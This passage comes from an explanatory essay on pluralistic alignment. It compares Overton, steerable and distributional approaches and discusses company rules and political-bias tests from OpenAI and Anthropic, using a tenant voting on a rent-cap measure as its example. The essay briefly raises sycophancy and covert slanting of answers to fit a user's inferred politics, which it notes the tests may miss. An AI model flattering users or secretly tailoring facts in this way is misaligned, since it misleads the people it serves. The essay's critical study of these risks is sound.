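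Researchers could find the window for Measure R by surveying residents, grouping similar answers and keeping the groups with enough support. Someone has to choose the cut-off. If it is 10 per cent, a view that 8 per cent of residents hold disappears from every answer. On factual questions, the second half of the definition could also allow a popular mistake to qualify as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the risk of false balance and suggest stating how well supported each answer is, though they note that models struggle to do this.

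A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone specifies. Given a question and an attribute, such as "give priority to current tenants", the model should give an answer consistent with that attribute. This resembles personalisation, but a tenant can name any perspective, including her landlord's. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as "renter" can produce stereotyped answers.

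A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where *P*_M is the model's probability of giving answer *y*, *P*_H is the share of people who give it, and *g* is the population. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it makes a strange adviser. If 60 per cent of residents think the cap is fair, Dana has a 60 per cent chance of hearing that it is and a 40 per cent chance of hearing that it isn't.

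A model can match the opinions of a whole city and still be wrong about groups within it, just as it can be wrong about individuals. To adapt an example from Wu and Bodhwani, suppose tenants and landlords are equally numerous, and 80 per cent of tenants and 20 per cent of landlords support the cap. A model that reverses the two figures still correctly predicts 50 per cent support overall. Within each group, however, the total variation distance between predicted and actual opinions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6.

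| Kind of pluralism | Answer to "Is the rent cap fair?" | Worry it addresses | Worry it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | The main reasonable views and the reasons for them | Entrenchment and fragmentation | Whoever defines "reasonable" influences all users |
| Steerable | The answer from a perspective the user names | Defaults that fit some groups badly | Entrenchment, if users always name their own side |
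| Distributional | "Yes" or "no", in the same proportions as the population | Homogenisation through one common answer | An individual gets an answer partly by chance |

Personalisation is a separate aim from all three. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model could predict each user's preferences accurately without representing disagreement across a population. For example, Dana's assistant might predict exactly what she thinks of Measure R but never explain why anyone opposes it.

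Research has concentrated more on steerable and distributional pluralism than on Overton pluralism, in which a model presents a range of views. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both a kind of pluralism and a real human population to compare the model with. Some papers counted more than once, giving 16 entries for steerable pluralism, 18 for distributional and four for Overton. All four Overton entries treated the population as a whole, so none tested whether a model covers the range of views within a country or a demographic group.

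Presenting a range of views may now take less computing power. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with several models of particular communities and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present a range of views directly.

### The companies' own rules

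OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) makes models neutral by default but lets users steer them. It covers OpenAI's own products and the applications that other developers build with its models. Models are supposed to follow a chain of command that runs from OpenAI to developers to users. Kirk and colleagues' tiers are similar, but have the law at the top.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists objectivity and avoiding sycophancy among the user-level rules, which are defaults that users can change with instructions. Another user-level rule allows the model to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, developers can adjust an assistant's style but can't present the assistant as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda.

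A lot then depends on whether Dana asked for one side or the model only guessed from her profile that she wants it. OpenAI's test of political bias penalises one-sided coverage of a legitimate dispute unless the user asked for it.

The test contains about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer for five faults:

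- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI allows a model to mirror the user's tone but expects its reasoning, coverage and facts to stay neutral. Kelley and Riedl propose something very similar.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had the worst scores, at 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than earlier ones. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself, used its own model to grade the answers, and has since released newer models than those tested.

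The slant in this test comes from the wording of the message. OpenAI doesn't mention memory or user profiles in its account of the test, so the results don't show whether a model slants its answer to a neutral question when it already has information about the user's politics. The test also leaves out web search, where tailoring could affect which sources a user sees.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes answers about recipes, code and homework, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 100 were political, the estimate would allow bias in up to 1 per cent of political answers. Grading answers one at a time can also miss the kind of slight lean that the Princeton audits measured, because each answer might seem balanced even if the model consistently puts the user's preferred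 candidate first.

OpenAI could fill this gap with the landlord test, keeping the questions neutral and putting the slant in the profile. Outside researchers could try something similar, since OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it was releasing prompts used to test models against the rules. Jain and colleagues argue that tests without user context may significantly underestimate sycophancy.

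Anthropic's test of even-handedness grades answers in pairs, which makes unequal treatment easier to see. But the result can depend on the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the company checked its Claude graders by having GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 and the Claude graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes judged a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Similarly, a grader that checks mainly for neutral language could miss the difference if a model writes Dana's letter for Measure R but only politely acknowledges her landlord's request for a letter against it.

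### The positions applied to Measure R

The positions differ least on Dana's request for a prediction of her vote. She has asked what she would do, so the assistant should use what it knows about her. Privacy concerns would be more serious if the assistant volunteered the prediction or passed it to a campaign.

Most of them also support writing her letter to the newspaper. Sorensen and colleagues list writing assistance among the uses of steerable pluralism, and OpenAI's test allows one-sided writing on request. A rule that every answer on a contentious subject must include several viewpoints would put the landlords' case in a letter that Dana has to sign. A company with such a rule would need an exception for writing in the user's name.

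When Dana asks whether the measure would make flats easier to find, a model that adapts only its tone would give her and her landlord the same forecast in different words. If the evidence is inconclusive, an Overton-pluralistic answer would give both of them several forecasts and explain how well supported each one is. A steerable model could report what a tenants' group expects, if it labels the forecast as the group's. The argument from free choice does little to justify secretly slanting the forecast, because Dana is asking to find out something she doesn't know.

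The positions differ more when the tenant asks, "Should I vote for it?" A fully personalised model would recommend a vote based on her profile. An Overton-pluralistic model would set out the main views and leave the decision to her. A steerable model could reason from a priority she names, such as keeping current tenants in their homes. This last approach seems best because it uses her values without guessing at them. The model would give her landlord the same account of the likely effects, and would recommend a different vote only if his stated priorities called for it.

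A standing instruction is harder still. Suppose Dana tells her assistant always to take the tenants' side and leave out landlords' arguments. Obeying respects her choice but conflicts with the need for common material. Under Kirk and colleagues' framework, the company would decide. A reasonable compromise is to follow the instruction when choosing arguments but keep factual claims and forecasts the same for everyone. The assistant should also occasionally remind her that the instruction is active, since she may have given it months before Measure R was on the ballot.
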